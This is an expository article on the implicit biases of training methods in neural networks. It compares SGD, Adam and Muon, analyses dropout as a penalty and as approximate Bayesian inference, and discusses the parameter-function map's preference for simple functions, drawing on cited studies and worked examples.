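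The same function can have a flat minimum and a sharp one, so flatness cannot be what makes it generalise. Flatness might still be correlated with generalisation among the solutions that training reaches, since SGD is unlikely to go from ordinary initial weights to a point like (100, 0.01). *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) cites a large comparison in which flatness measures were the most promising predictors of generalisation. However, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) describes synthetic tasks in which both flat and sharp networks generalise perfectly, and links their sharpness to the geometry of the boundary between classes, so a sharp minimum may sometimes mean only that the correct function has an intricate boundary.

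Geiping and colleagues also tested whether good generalisation needs random batches. They trained ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 with all 50,000 training images in every batch. With the usual settings, the network fitted the data poorly and generalised poorly. They then trained for more steps, limited the size of the gradients, and added an explicit penalty on gradient norms modelled on the implicit penalty of SGD. Accuracy on held-out images rose to 95.68%, about the same as a strong SGD baseline. This version still distorted the training images at random, as is common, but a version with no randomness in its batches or images also exceeded 95%.

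The experiment shows that noise is not necessary, at least for this network and dataset. It does not show that SGD has no useful bias, because the researchers had to add a similar bias back explicitly. If anything, it supports the view that the penalty matters and that random batches provide it with little computation. The comparison may even have favoured SGD, since the researchers kept an architecture that others had probably chosen because it works well with SGD.

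### Strong patterns first

Linear networks with several layers fit strong patterns before weak ones, and the timing shows more specifically what SGD prefers. With two layers, the network computes VUx, where U and V are weight matrices and x is the input. If the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, one matrix, the average product of outputs and inputs, contains everything the network has to learn. The singular values of this matrix measure the strength of the separate patterns, or components, in the data.

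Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, set out the standard result for training that starts from very small weights aligned with these components. If a component has strength s in the data and strength σ in the network so far, then under gradient flow

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ).

While σ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, and it levels off as it approaches s. Learning a component therefore takes time roughly proportional to 1/s. Suppose two components have strengths 4 and 1 in the data, and both start at 0.001 in the network. The strong one reaches 99% of its final value at time 1.6, when the weak one has reached only about 2%. The weak one reaches 99% at about time 5.8. In between, the loss plateaus while the weights are close to a saddle point, where the gradient is almost zero but the loss can still fall.

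Gradient descent thus moves through solutions of increasing rank. If a low-rank solution fits the data, training ends there. If the data require every component, the network eventually learns them all, and the order affects the result only if training stops early. This preference for a few strong patterns can mislead even when few patterns matter, because a strong one may be an artifact of data collection.

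### Adam and the choice of axes

For each weight, Adam divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. A weight with large gradients therefore moves about as far in each step as one with small gradients. Sign descent is an idealised version of Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every weight by the same amount.

In the example with one observation (input (1, 2), output 5), the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent moves w₂ twice as fast as w₁ and ends at w = (1, 2). Sign descent moves both weights at the same speed and, if its steps shrink as it converges, ends at w = (5/3, 5/3). It then predicts 1.67 for the new input (1, 0), while gradient descent predicts 1. Adam behaves almost exactly like sign descent here, because the gradients of w₂ are twice as large as those of w₁ but Adam divides them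 by a number that is also twice as large. The small difference comes from a tiny "stability constant" that Adam adds to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.

(5/3, 5/3) has the smallest l∞ norm (the largest absolute value of any weight) of all the solutions that fit the observation. Choosing it means guessing that one unit of either input has the same effect on the output. Sign descent's predictions still depend on the units, though less than gradient descent's. If we change the units so that the second input is 0.5 or 20 instead of 2, sign descent predicts 3.33 or 0.24 for (1, 0), while gradient descent predicts 4 or 0.01.

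Sign descent's solution also depends on the choice of axes. Suppose we describe each input by its position along the direction (1, 2) and its position perpendicular to that direction. The second coordinate of the training input is then zero, so sign descent changes only the first weight. In the original axes, the solution is (1, 2) and the prediction is 1. Gradient descent gives this answer with either set of axes.

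*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) studies the choice of axes inside a network. If a network represents a table as the product of two matrices, U and the transpose of V, then rotating U and V in the same way leaves the table unchanged. Gradient descent produces the same table at every step whether it starts from the original or the rotated matrices, but Adam generally does not. The solution Adam reaches can therefore depend on coordinates that don't affect the function the network computes, so Adam's preference is hard to describe as a belief about functions.

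To see how much this matters, Singh used each optimiser to recover a 40 by 40 table of rank 3 from random weighted sums of its cells, with fewer than a third as many sums as cells. The optimisers all fitted the sums, but they recovered different tables. Gradient descent, Muon and two other rules that don't depend on the internal axes reached a relative error below 0.3 with a suitable learning rate, but none of the five rules that rescale each coordinate separately did. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 over a hundredfold range of learning rates. When Singh made Adam's divisors gradually more alike across weights, the error fell from 0.57 to 0.20, so the separate rescaling seems to cause most of the difference.

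A rule that ignores the axes can still give a poor answer. One such rule had an error of 0.61, worse than Adam's, because it built up weak patterns too quickly. Singh also chose each learning rate by comparing the results with the hidden table, which nobody could do with a real problem. At the learning rate that fitted the data fastest, Muon recovered the table poorly.

The dependence on axes also appears in transformers. Their attention layers contain pairs of weight matrices that affect the attention scores only through their product. Singh trained transformers that computed the same function at the start and differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. Under Adam they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training these products differed by 56%. Zhang and colleagues varied how strongly an Adam-like optimiser rescales each weight. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs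 in a hundred classes, stronger rescaling reduced the loss on most images but could increase it on the hardest ones.

### The margins that Adam and Muon maximise

Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It takes a running average of the layer's gradients and sets every non-zero singular value of that average to 1, so each step moves the weights equally far along every component, however weak. In practice, it uses a fast approximation of this method. Muon often trains networks faster than Adam, and developers have used it for large language models, including DeepSeek-V4. In the one-observation example, Muon reaches the same solution as gradient descent, (1, 2). The two weights form a matrix with a single row, which has only one singular value, so Muon follows the same direction as gradient descent.

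Gradient descent on a classification task tends towards the solution with the largest margin relative to the l2 norm of the weights. Gronich and Vardi prove a corresponding result for Adam with the l∞ norm. For Muon, the norm is the largest spectral norm (largest singular value) of any weight matrix. Adding components as strong as the strongest existing one does not increase this norm, but it does increase the l2 norm. Muon's norm therefore does not favour solutions with few components.

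Muon often trains the weight matrices while Adam trains the remaining weights. The norm then combines the two optimizers' measures, with a relative weighting that depends on the ratio of their learning rates. Changing this ratio to speed up training therefore also changes which solution counts as the smallest.

The theorems need several conditions:

- The task has two classes, the loss has an exponential tail like the logistic loss, and the steps are infinitely small.
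- The network is homogeneous and its output changes smoothly with the weights. Squared ReLUs satisfy this, but ordinary ReLUs do not.
- The learning rate shrinks fast enough, while still adding up to infinity over time.
- The direction of the weights converges, with every training example on the correct side of the boundary.
- Adam has no stability constant, and its average of squared gradients has at least as long a memory as its average of gradients.

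Even then, the theorems guarantee only the first-order conditions for a largest margin, as for gradient descent on deep networks.

The margin Adam maximises depends on whether its stability constant is negligible. Gradients shrink towards zero late in training, so any fixed constant eventually dominates the divisor in Adam's update. Adam then divides every weight's step by nearly the same number and behaves like gradient descent. This is why an earlier analysis that kept the constant found that a version of Adam maximises the l2 margin. Both theorems are correct in their own limits, but Gronich and Vardi argue that the constant is usually negligible throughout real training, which makes the l∞ result more relevant to practice.

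Gronich and Vardi tested the prediction by training small networks to classify 2,048 handwritten digits as odd or even, until the loss was as low as 10⁻⁸. Normalised gradient descent reached the largest l2 margin and Muon the largest spectral margin, while Adam and Signum (sign descent with momentum) reached the largest l∞ margins. The pattern also held for ordinary ReLUs, which the proof does not cover. These results show that the optimiser affects the kind of margin, but not which kind leads to better predictions.

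### Where SGD generalises and Muon does not

Dragutinović and colleagues looked for tasks on which Muon's equal treatment of components would be harmful. Their theory uses spectral gradient descent, a simplified Muon without momentum. In a two-layer linear network that starts near zero, each component's strength grows as t² until it reaches its final value s. If the final strengths are 1 and 4, the weak component finishes at time 1 and the strong one at time 2. Under gradient descent, the strong component would finish when the weak one had hardly started. Spectral gradient descent also learns all the heads of a simplified attention layer together, whereas gradient descent learns them one at a time.

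In one test, Dragutinović and colleagues added a bright pixel to every training image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The pixel's position depended on the digit, so a network could use either to classify the image. They tested the networks on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated a different digit. With a pixel of standard brightness, the network trained with SGD relied mainly on the digit for much longer than the one trained with Muon. By the end of training, the SGD network classified the conflicting images by the digit more often than by the pixel, and the Muon network did the opposite. The last hidden layers of both networks represented both features, so the networks differed in how heavily they relied on each.

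At low pixel intensities, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel, and at high intensities Muon did better. The explanation, which fits the theory of linear networks, is that SGD concentrates on whichever feature is stronger, while Muon learns both from the start. SGD therefore has the advantage when the digit is stronger than the pixel, and Muon has it when the pixel is stronger. Earlier studies had concluded that SGD's preference for simple, dominant features makes it worse than Adam or Muon when the training data contain a misleading cue, but this experiment shows that the conclusion depends on how strong the cue is. However, the comparison across intensities used each network's best accuracy at any point in training, and finding that point requires images without the misleading pixel, which a developer who didn't know about the cue would not have.

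A second experiment tested whether a network would find a rule shared by several kinds of data. It used seven input domains and seven output domains. Each input domain encoded the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of vectors, and the network always had to map a given number to the same target vector. Each domain had its own input or output layer, but all shared a hidden layer of 64 by 64 weights. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings, which matched each input domain to the output domain with the same index and to the next one.

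SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted the training pairings perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the correct outputs for the 35 unseen pairings, and its hidden layer had an approximate rank of 4, the smallest the task allows. The network trained with spectral gradient descent memorised the training pairings one by one and did poorly on the unseen ones, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank.

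The difference comes from how the gradients add up. Every training pairing contributes to a representation that serves all the domains, so under SGD this representation grows fastest and fits the data before separate solutions develop. Spectral gradient descent discards the size of each component of the gradient, which removes the shared representation's advantage. More data of the same kind would not help, because both networks already fit it perfectly. SGD's bias toward a shared rule was correct here because the researchers had designed the task so that the domains share one.

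The third test used small transformers. Dragutinović and colleagues trained them to count around a cycle of eight numbers in jumps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3, then tested them on jumps of −2. The transformer trained with SGD handled the new jump nearly as well as the jump of 2, while those trained with Muon, Adam and AdamW did not. But SGD lost its advantage when the researchers replaced the squared error with cross-entropy, or added layer normalisation or the usual feedforward layers. It also did poorly when they made the attention heads smaller. Language models use cross-entropy, normalisation and feedforward layers, and researchers cannot yet train them well with SGD at large scale. The experiment is therefore better evidence about a mechanism than about which optimiser to use for language models.

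Another result supports that mechanism. Presenting the jumps in a planned order did not help Muon with the unseen jump. Activating the weights gradually, one head at a time and row by row within each head, did help AdamW, although the method's success varied greatly with the learning rate. The order in which the network's parts develop seems to matter more here than the order of the examples.

### Where Muon generalises better

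Muon generally does best on standard benchmarks. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained two image networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and two GPT-2-style language models on web text. They gave every optimiser the same amount of training and tuned its learning rate separately. They then tested the image networks on photographs with noise, blur and other distortions, and the language models on text with typing errors. Muon had the best average result for all four networks, though SGD was slightly ahead on two of the four families of distortion for ResNet-18, one of the image networks. They did not test SGD on the language models, because it does not train such models effectively.

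Muon's features also transferred better to new tasks. Ruan and colleagues froze the image networks and trained a simple classifier on their outputs for satellite images, food, flowers and cars. Muon matched or beat the alternatives in all eight combinations of network and task. Language models trained with Muon also did better after further training on instructions, even though the researchers used Adam to train every model at that stage.

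These tests require something different from the counting and pairing tasks. A blurred photograph of a dog has the same label as a clear one, and a network that relies on many features can still recognise the dog when the blur has destroyed some of them. To handle an unseen pairing of domains, a network must have learned the one rule behind its separate examples. Many independent features do not help it learn that rule, and they can make it easier to fit each example separately.

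The two studies also interpret effective rank differently. In the routing task, a high effective rank was a sign of memorisation, because four components were enough. Ruan and colleagues measured an average effective rank of 6.88 with Muon, 3.39 with SGD and 1.86 with Adam in the hidden features of their vision transformer, and they interpret the higher rank as a sign of richer features. Both interpretations are reasonable for their own data, since distinguishing a thousand kinds of object probably takes more than a few features.

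Some of Muon's advantage on the benchmarks may come from speed. Ruan and colleagues gave each optimiser the same amount of training, and Muon trains faster, so its networks may have been further along. But they also prove that, in a simplified one-layer classifier, Muon has a larger average margin than Adam at the same training loss, and a larger one than gradient descent unless the loss is extremely small. In that model, each class has one feature that it shares with related classes and one of its own that is at least as strong, so the setup favours an optimiser that learns the two more evenly.

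## What does dropout assume, and is it a form of Bayesian inference?

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, so the network has to predict well without relying on any one of them. This amounts to assuming that the evidence for an answer is spread over many redundant cues, any of which may be missing. Some researchers interpret dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. That interpretation provides an estimate of uncertainty that takes little computation, but with a fixed dropout rate the estimated uncertainty does not shrink as it should when evidence accumulates.

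### The penalty hidden in the masks

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced dropout in 2012 to stop units from becoming useful only in combination with particular other units. For every training example, the algorithm draws a new random mask, which keeps each unit with probability p and otherwise sets its output to zero. It divides the outputs of the kept units by p, so the average signal stays the same. After training, the network normally runs with every unit on.

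In linear regression with dropout on the inputs, we can calculate the effect of the masks exactly. Input j contributes wⱼxⱼ to the output on average, but under any one mask its contribution is either 0 or wⱼxⱼ/p. The variance of this contribution is ((1 − p)/p)wⱼ²xⱼ². The expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction, and the variances add up because the masks are independent. Averaged over masks, the training loss is therefore

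Σ(y − w·x)² + ((1 − p)/p) Σⱼ wⱼ²Sⱼ,

where the first sum runs over the training examples and Sⱼ is the sum of the squared values of input j across them. Dropout thus penalises large contributions to the output, whereas an l2 penalty penalises large weights.

In the example with one observation (input (1, 2), output 5), the contributions are w₁ and 2w₂, and they must sum to 5 for a perfect fit. The sum of their squares is smallest when both are 2.5, so in the limit of weak dropout, as p approaches 1, the solution is w = (2.5, 1.25). This predicts 2.5 for the new input (1, 0), while the solution with the smallest l2 norm predicts 1 and the one with the smallest l1 norm predicts 0. The squared contributions sum to 12.5 for the dropout solution, 17 for the l2 solution and 25 for the l1 solution.

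This answer does not depend on units. If someone records the second input as 0.5 or 20 instead of 2, its weight changes to compensate and the prediction for (1, 0) is still 2.5. But the answer does depend on how people divide the evidence into inputs. If the dataset contains the second input twice, three inputs share the output equally and the prediction for the first input alone falls to 1.67.

Spreading the prediction evenly across inputs is sensible when each cue is informative by itself, as a person's face, voice and gait all help to identify them, but not when one input determines the answer and the rest are irrelevant. Dropout also penalizes large weights on rare cues only lightly, because Sⱼ is small for an input that is usually zero. For the same weight, a word that appears in 1% of documents gets a hundredth of the penalty of a word that appears in all of them.

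Stronger dropout shrinks the predictions as well. With p = 0.5, the solution is (1.67, 0.83), which predicts only 3.33 for the training input. More data of the same kind does not reduce this shrinkage, because Sⱼ and the error term both grow in proportion to the number of examples. A hundred copies of the observation still give 3.33. A true prior, by contrast, loses influence as evidence accumulates. Under the Gaussian prior with variance 1 and noise of variance 1, the prediction would rise from 4.17 with one copy to 4.99 with a hundred.

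### Penalty and noise in deep networks

Deep networks have no such exact formula. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separate two effects of dropout on these networks. Dropout changes the expected loss that training minimises, and it adds noise to each gradient because each step uses one random mask instead of averaging over all masks.

They approximate the change in the loss by a penalty. A unit with output h adds about

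½ × ((1 − p)/p) × h² × (second derivative of the loss with respect to h).

In linear regression, the second derivative for input j is 2wⱼ², so the approximation reproduces the penalty derived above. For an LSTM (a network that reads text one word at a time) trained with half its hidden units dropped, the approximation accounted for more than 80% of the actual change in the loss.

In the version of the penalty that Wei and colleagues use in their experiments, each output of a classifier is weighted by q(1 − q), where q is its predicted probability. This weight is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and about 0.01 at q = 0.99, so dropout mainly stabilises uncertain predictions.

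Wei and colleagues isolated the effect of the noise by averaging each gradient over k dropout masks. This leaves the expected loss unchanged and divides the variance of the dropout noise by k, so any difference in the results must come from the noise. They trained LSTMs on two small text collections and measured perplexity, where lower is better. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between.

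| Training method | Penn Treebank | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 122.16 | 144.12 |
| Best l2 penalty | 112.04 | 137.50 |
| Dropout averaged over 32 masks | 89.12 | 98.10 |
| Approximate penalty alone | 84.52 | 92.26 |
| Standard dropout | 73.76 | 90.97 |
| Approximate penalty plus artificial noise | 72.99 | 84.57 |

Averaging over 32 masks removed nearly all the noise and clearly worsened the results, though they were still much better than with no dropout. Performance recovered when the researchers added suitable noise back to a version that averaged over four masks. Their approximate penalty and artificial noise together matched or beat dropout without switching off any units. The weighting towards undecided answers was essential, because a penalty that treated every output equally reached only 108.76 on Penn Treebank, barely better than the l2 penalty.

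The noise seems to matter only when data are scarce. On WikiText-103, which has about 103 million tokens (words or pieces of words), a transformer without regularisation reached a perplexity of 29.45, where lower is better. The approximate penalty alone brought this down to 24.12, and standard dropout reached 23.39. Averaging each gradient over four masks, which reduces the noise, gave 23.14. On this large dataset, most of the benefit therefore came from the penalty, the part of dropout we can most easily read as an assumption about the data.

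### Dropout as approximate inference

Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argue that a network trained with dropout already contains an estimate of its own uncertainty. Their argument uses variational inference, a method for problems in which the exact posterior is too hard to compute. One chooses a family of simpler distributions over the weights and finds the member q that is closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. Minimising it is equivalent to minimising

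−(average of log P(D | w) under q) + KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second keeps q close to the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani choose a family in which the weights leaving a unit are either all zero or all equal to their learned values. Drawing weights from q is then the same as drawing a dropout mask, so the first term is the ordinary dropout loss. With a Gaussian prior, the second term is approximately weight decay if the layers are wide, as they explain in their appendix. On this account, anyone who trains with dropout and weight decay is fitting an approximate posterior for a deep Gaussian process, a chain of Gaussian processes in which each one's output is the next one's input.

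In practice, this gives a method called Monte Carlo dropout. The user leaves dropout on after training, runs the same input through the network many times, and takes the average output as the prediction and the spread as the uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani tried this on a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Far beyond the training data, a network with standard dropout predicted an implausible value with high confidence. With Monte Carlo dropout the prediction was still implausible, but the spread was large enough to show that it was unreliable.

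The example with one observation shows how this spread can go wrong. With p = 0.5 and no weight decay, the dropout predictions have a variance of 5.6 for the training input (1, 2) and 2.8 for the new input (1, 0). The exact posterior for a noise-free observation had variances of 0 and 0.8. The dropout variance is twice as large for the training input as for the new one, and this ratio is the same for every dropout rate. The spread reflects the size of the contributions to the output, whether or not the data have determined them. This model is much smaller than the wide networks Gal and Ghahramani had in mind, but the same problem appears in a more general result.

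### Duplicated evidence

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that duplicating the dataset does not change the dropout distribution. Training minimises an average loss plus a regulariser, and duplicating every example leaves the average unchanged. The best weights therefore stay the same, and so does the distribution that the dropout masks produce from them. A Bayesian would treat a thousand independent observations of the same values as much stronger evidence than one, so the posterior would narrow.

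In their simplest example, a network estimates the average of a quantity by summing d units, and dropout keeps each unit with probability p. The standard deviation of the estimate is always √((1 − p)/(dp)) times its mean. With ten units and p = 0.5, an estimate of 10 has a standard deviation of about 3.2, whether it comes from ten observations or ten million. If the estimate is 0, the standard deviation is 0 too.

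This can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two options, one of which pays slightly more often. It uses Thompson sampling, which means it draws a sample from its beliefs and picks the option that looks better in that sample. A proper posterior narrows, so mistakes become rare. With dropout, there is always some chance that the mask switches off every unit that estimates the value of the better option. With ten units and p = 0.5, this alone makes the agent choose the worse option on average at least once in about 2,000 rounds, however long it runs. Osband and colleagues also tested dropout on harder exploration problems, and it failed on the larger versions even after tuning.

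One reply is that the derivation by Gal and Ghahramani prescribes weight decay proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of examples, so duplicating the data should halve the weight decay. This makes the lemma less general than it looks, but it does not change the result in the example with d units, where the ratio of standard deviation to mean is the same for any amount of weight decay.

A better reply is to let the dropout rate depend on the data. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) learns the rate along with the weights by minimising the variational objective. One term in this objective pushes the rate towards 0.5, but its influence shrinks as 1/N, where N is the number of training examples, so the rate should fall to zero with unlimited data. A 0-or-1 mask does not allow the usual gradients for the rate, so the method replaces the mask with values between 0 and 1, most of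 them close to 0 or 1.

They tested the method on noisy points along a straight line. As the dataset grew from 10 to 10,000 points, the learned rates fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4, and the model's uncertainty about the function fell too. The network had 1,024 units in each hidden layer, and for that many units at a rate of 0.3, the formula above gives a standard deviation of only about 2% of the mean. A wide network can therefore have a small spread even when the data have hardly changed the rate, so rates as high as 0.2 to 0.4 can be consistent with a line that 10,000 points determine very precisely. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation in the long run, but point out that there is no guarantee of how fast it improves or how far it remains from exact inference.

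### Priors that do not add up

Another line of criticism concerns the mathematics of the Bayesian interpretation and applies differently to the two common versions of dropout. Gaussian dropout multiplies each signal by a random number with mean 1 instead of switching units off. In 2015 Diederik Kingma and colleagues interpreted it as variational inference under a log-uniform prior, whose density is proportional to 1/|w|. They chose this prior because it is the only one that adds no weight shrinkage to dropout's own effect.

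*Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) shows that this prior generally leads to no valid posterior. The area under 1/|w| is infinite near zero, and it stays infinite after multiplying by the likelihood, because the data usually still have some probability when a weight is zero. The posterior therefore can't be scaled to sum to one. Cutting the prior off at very small and very large weights makes the posterior valid, but the result depends on the choice of cut-offs. In a model with one weight and one observation, the posterior mean can approach zero, any positive number or infinity as the lower cut-off shrinks towards zero and the upper one grows, depending on how fast each moves.

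Ordinary dropout avoids this fault because Gal and Ghahramani use a proper Gaussian prior, but it has a different one. The KL divergence between q and the prior is undefined, because q puts all its probability on particular settings of the weights, and the prior gives each of those settings probability zero. Gal and Ghahramani had proposed fixing this by adding a tiny amount of noise to the weights, and Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis proposed restricting the weights to a fine grid instead. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018), a longer paper by Hron's group, proves that both fixes lead to the same training objective in the limit, once one subtracts a constant that grows to infinity. This makes the derivation more rigorous, but the objective is no longer a true divergence, and choosing the prior's settings by minimising it may work badly.

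Hron and colleagues recommend giving up the Bayesian interpretation of Gaussian dropout and treating the method as penalised fitting, which can still work well. *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018) proposes a prior with several levels that is consistent with Gaussian dropout at a fixed rate. This answers the objection to the log-uniform prior. But a fixed rate fixes the spread of each weight relative to its mean, so the approximation still cannot become more certain as data accumulate.

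### Dropout as part of the prior

Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth (2019), in *Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior*, avoid many of these difficulties by treating the masks as part of the prior instead of as an approximate posterior. If each weight has a Gaussian prior and a random mask multiplies it by 0 or 1, the product has a "spike-and-slab" prior. With probability 1 − p the product is zero (the spike), and otherwise it comes from the Gaussian (the slab). All the weights leaving a unit share one mask value, so the prior belief is that each unit either matters or has no effect. This equivalence is exact and holds for any activation function. Other kinds of noise correspond to other priors. For example, multiplying by Rayleigh-distributed noise gives the Laplace prior associated with the l1 solution.

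Training with dropout then approximately finds the most probable weights under this prior. The exact objective averages the probability of the data over all masks and then takes the logarithm. Dropout averages the logarithms instead, which gives a lower bound on the exact objective. A single mask that fits badly hardly affects an average of probabilities but can greatly reduce an average of logarithms, so dropout pushes the network to do reasonably well under every mask. This is why the network spreads its predictions across cues, even though a spike-and-slab prior allows many of them to be irrelevant.

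Exact inference would also learn which inputs matter. Suppose that, in the example with one observation, each input has a 50% chance of mattering, and the slab and the noise both have variance 1. After the observation, the probability of mattering is 59% for the first input and 98% for the second. Dropout still draws masks at 50% for both. Dropout with the matching weight decay nevertheless gives a similar average prediction for (1, 0), 0.59 compared with 0.51 for the exact posterior. In this example, a network can therefore come close to the Bayesian prediction without learning from the data which inputs matter.

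### Dropout in language-model pretraining

Developers of language models use dropout much less than they once did. Hinton's group dropped half the units, whereas the 2018 and 2019 language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5 used a rate of 0.1. Meta's 2023 report on its LLaMA models does not mention dropout. Large models are usually pretrained on each piece of text only once, so they have little opportunity to memorise it.

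Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether dropout still helps under these conditions. They trained BERT, which fills in missing words, at dropout rates of 0 and 0.1, and two sizes of Pythia, which predicts the next word, at rates of 0 and 0.3. The models trained without dropout predicted held-out text better. Without dropout, Pythia was also better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and BERT was better at answering questions after further training and slightly better at judging whether one sentence follows from another. For the larger Pythia model, which had 1.4 billion parameters, a rate of 0.15 did less harm than 0.3 but still slowed learning. Applying dropout only in the first 35% of training, which earlier work had recommended, was also worse than leaving it out.

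This fits the analysis of the linear case, where the penalty distorts predictions by the same amount however much data there is. When data are scarce, dropout can still help because it prevents memorisation. Wei and colleagues trained on Penn Treebank for 150 passes over fewer than a million tokens, and dropout reduced perplexity by 40%. With a constant supply of new text, there is little memorisation to prevent, so the distortion is mostly harmful. Liu and colleagues themselves kept dropout on when they trained BERT further on small datasets for two or three passes.

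Liu and colleagues also looked for signs that dropout makes a network store facts redundantly by trying to change facts in the trained BERT models, for example by replacing the object of a relation. An editing method that alters the weights succeeded more often in the model trained without dropout. They suggest that dropout leads a network to keep several independent copies of a fact, which makes it harder to change them all. But they did not look for such copies directly, and a second method, which changes the network's internal signals instead of its weights, worked about equally well on both models.

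## Does the preference come from the training algorithm or from the architecture?

Both the architecture and the training algorithm contribute. The architecture favours simple functions before training begins, because many more settings of the weights compute a given simple function than a given complicated one. If researchers draw weights at random and keep only the networks that fit the training data, those networks generalise much better than chance. Networks trained by gradient descent usually generalise better still, particularly when data are scarce. Researchers disagree about how much each contributes, partly because nobody can find networks of practical size that fit the data by drawing weights at random.

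### From weights to functions

The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function that the network computes with those weights. In the earlier example, where the network computes w₁w₂x, the map takes five of the nine pairs of weights to the flat line. The prior P(f) is the probability that randomly drawn weights produce the function f.

Given a training set S without noise, a function either fits every example or doesn't, so its likelihood is 1 or 0. For a function that fits, Bayes' rule gives

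P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the probability that a random network fits all of S. Every other function has a posterior probability of zero. In principle, anyone could sample from this posterior by drawing random weights and discarding every network that makes a training error.

P_SGD(f | S) is the probability that SGD ends at f when the initial weights and batches are random. If it equals P_B(f | S) for every function, the training algorithm adds no preference.

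P_B and P_SGD can differ. Suppose a network has a single weight, whose starting value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 10. Values from 2 to 3 compute a function f, values from 6 to 9 compute a function g, and no other values fit the data. P_B is each function's share of the values that fit, which is 25% for f and 75% for g. P_SGD is the share of starting values from which training reaches each function. If the loss has a ridge at 4.5, gradient descent goes to f from every starting point below the ridge and to g from every point above it, so P_SGD is 45% for f and 55% for g.

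### Why simple functions take up more of weight space

Suppose each weight is a single bit, and fixing k of them switches off the rest of the network and so determines the function. The other weights can then have any values, so at least 2⁻ᵏ of all weight settings compute this function. This lower bound is about a thousandth for k = 10 and about 10⁻³⁰ for k = 100.

A converse argument shows that complicated functions cannot be very probable. An efficient code can give a function with probability 1/1024 a codeword of about 10 bits. If the architecture itself is easy to describe, the function therefore has a short description. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, apply a bound of this kind:

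P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) approximates the length of the shortest program for f, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound doesn't prove that a network favours simple functions, since simple functions could also have probabilities far below it.

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested the architecture without training by drawing random weights up to ten billion times for a small network. It had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs and one yes-or-no output, which allows 128 possible inputs and about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(89r), or about 1% for the most common one. If this formula holds down to the rarest function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. The common functions all had low Lempel–Ziv complexity, meaning that a compression algorithm can greatly shorten the list of each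 function's 128 outputs. Changing the distribution of the weights had little effect.

Lempel–Ziv complexity mainly detects repetition, so it is high for outputs that look random, even if a short program can produce them. The experiment is therefore not evidence that random networks follow Solomonoff's prior over programs, and Musat's results on random weights give little reason to expect that they do.

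Valle Pérez and colleagues also use the prior to bound the error on new data. If a learner draws its function from P_B(f | S) after seeing m independent examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its average error ε satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1).

For a two-class problem with 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees an average error below about 21% even if only one random network in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ fits the labels. Coin tosses would match all the labels with a probability of about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, and a P(S) that low gives a bound of 50%, which is no better than chance. The prior therefore helps if it makes the true labels much more probable than coin tosses would. To apply the bound to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues had to assume that SGD samples the solutions with zero training error almost uniformly.

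### Moving a network into its chaotic regime

A preference for simple functions has to be strong to have much effect, because there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each function's probability is proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two factors cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. With a slightly weaker preference, such as 2^(−0.8K), the functions of complexity 100 are together about 65,000 times as probable as those of complexity 20.

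Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this by weakening the preference in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They used ten-layer networks with tanh activations, which squash each signal to between −1 and 1, on the same kind of task with seven yes-or-no inputs. When the standard deviation setting for the random weights was 1, all levels of complexity were about equally likely. At a setting of 8, the networks were in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but most networks computed complex functions because there are so many more of them.

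Mingard and colleagues then used a variant of SGD to train both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs, and tested them on the rest. On simple targets, the chaotic network did much worse than the other. It typically learned a function more complex than the target, whereas the other network typically learned a simpler one. On very complex targets, both did badly.

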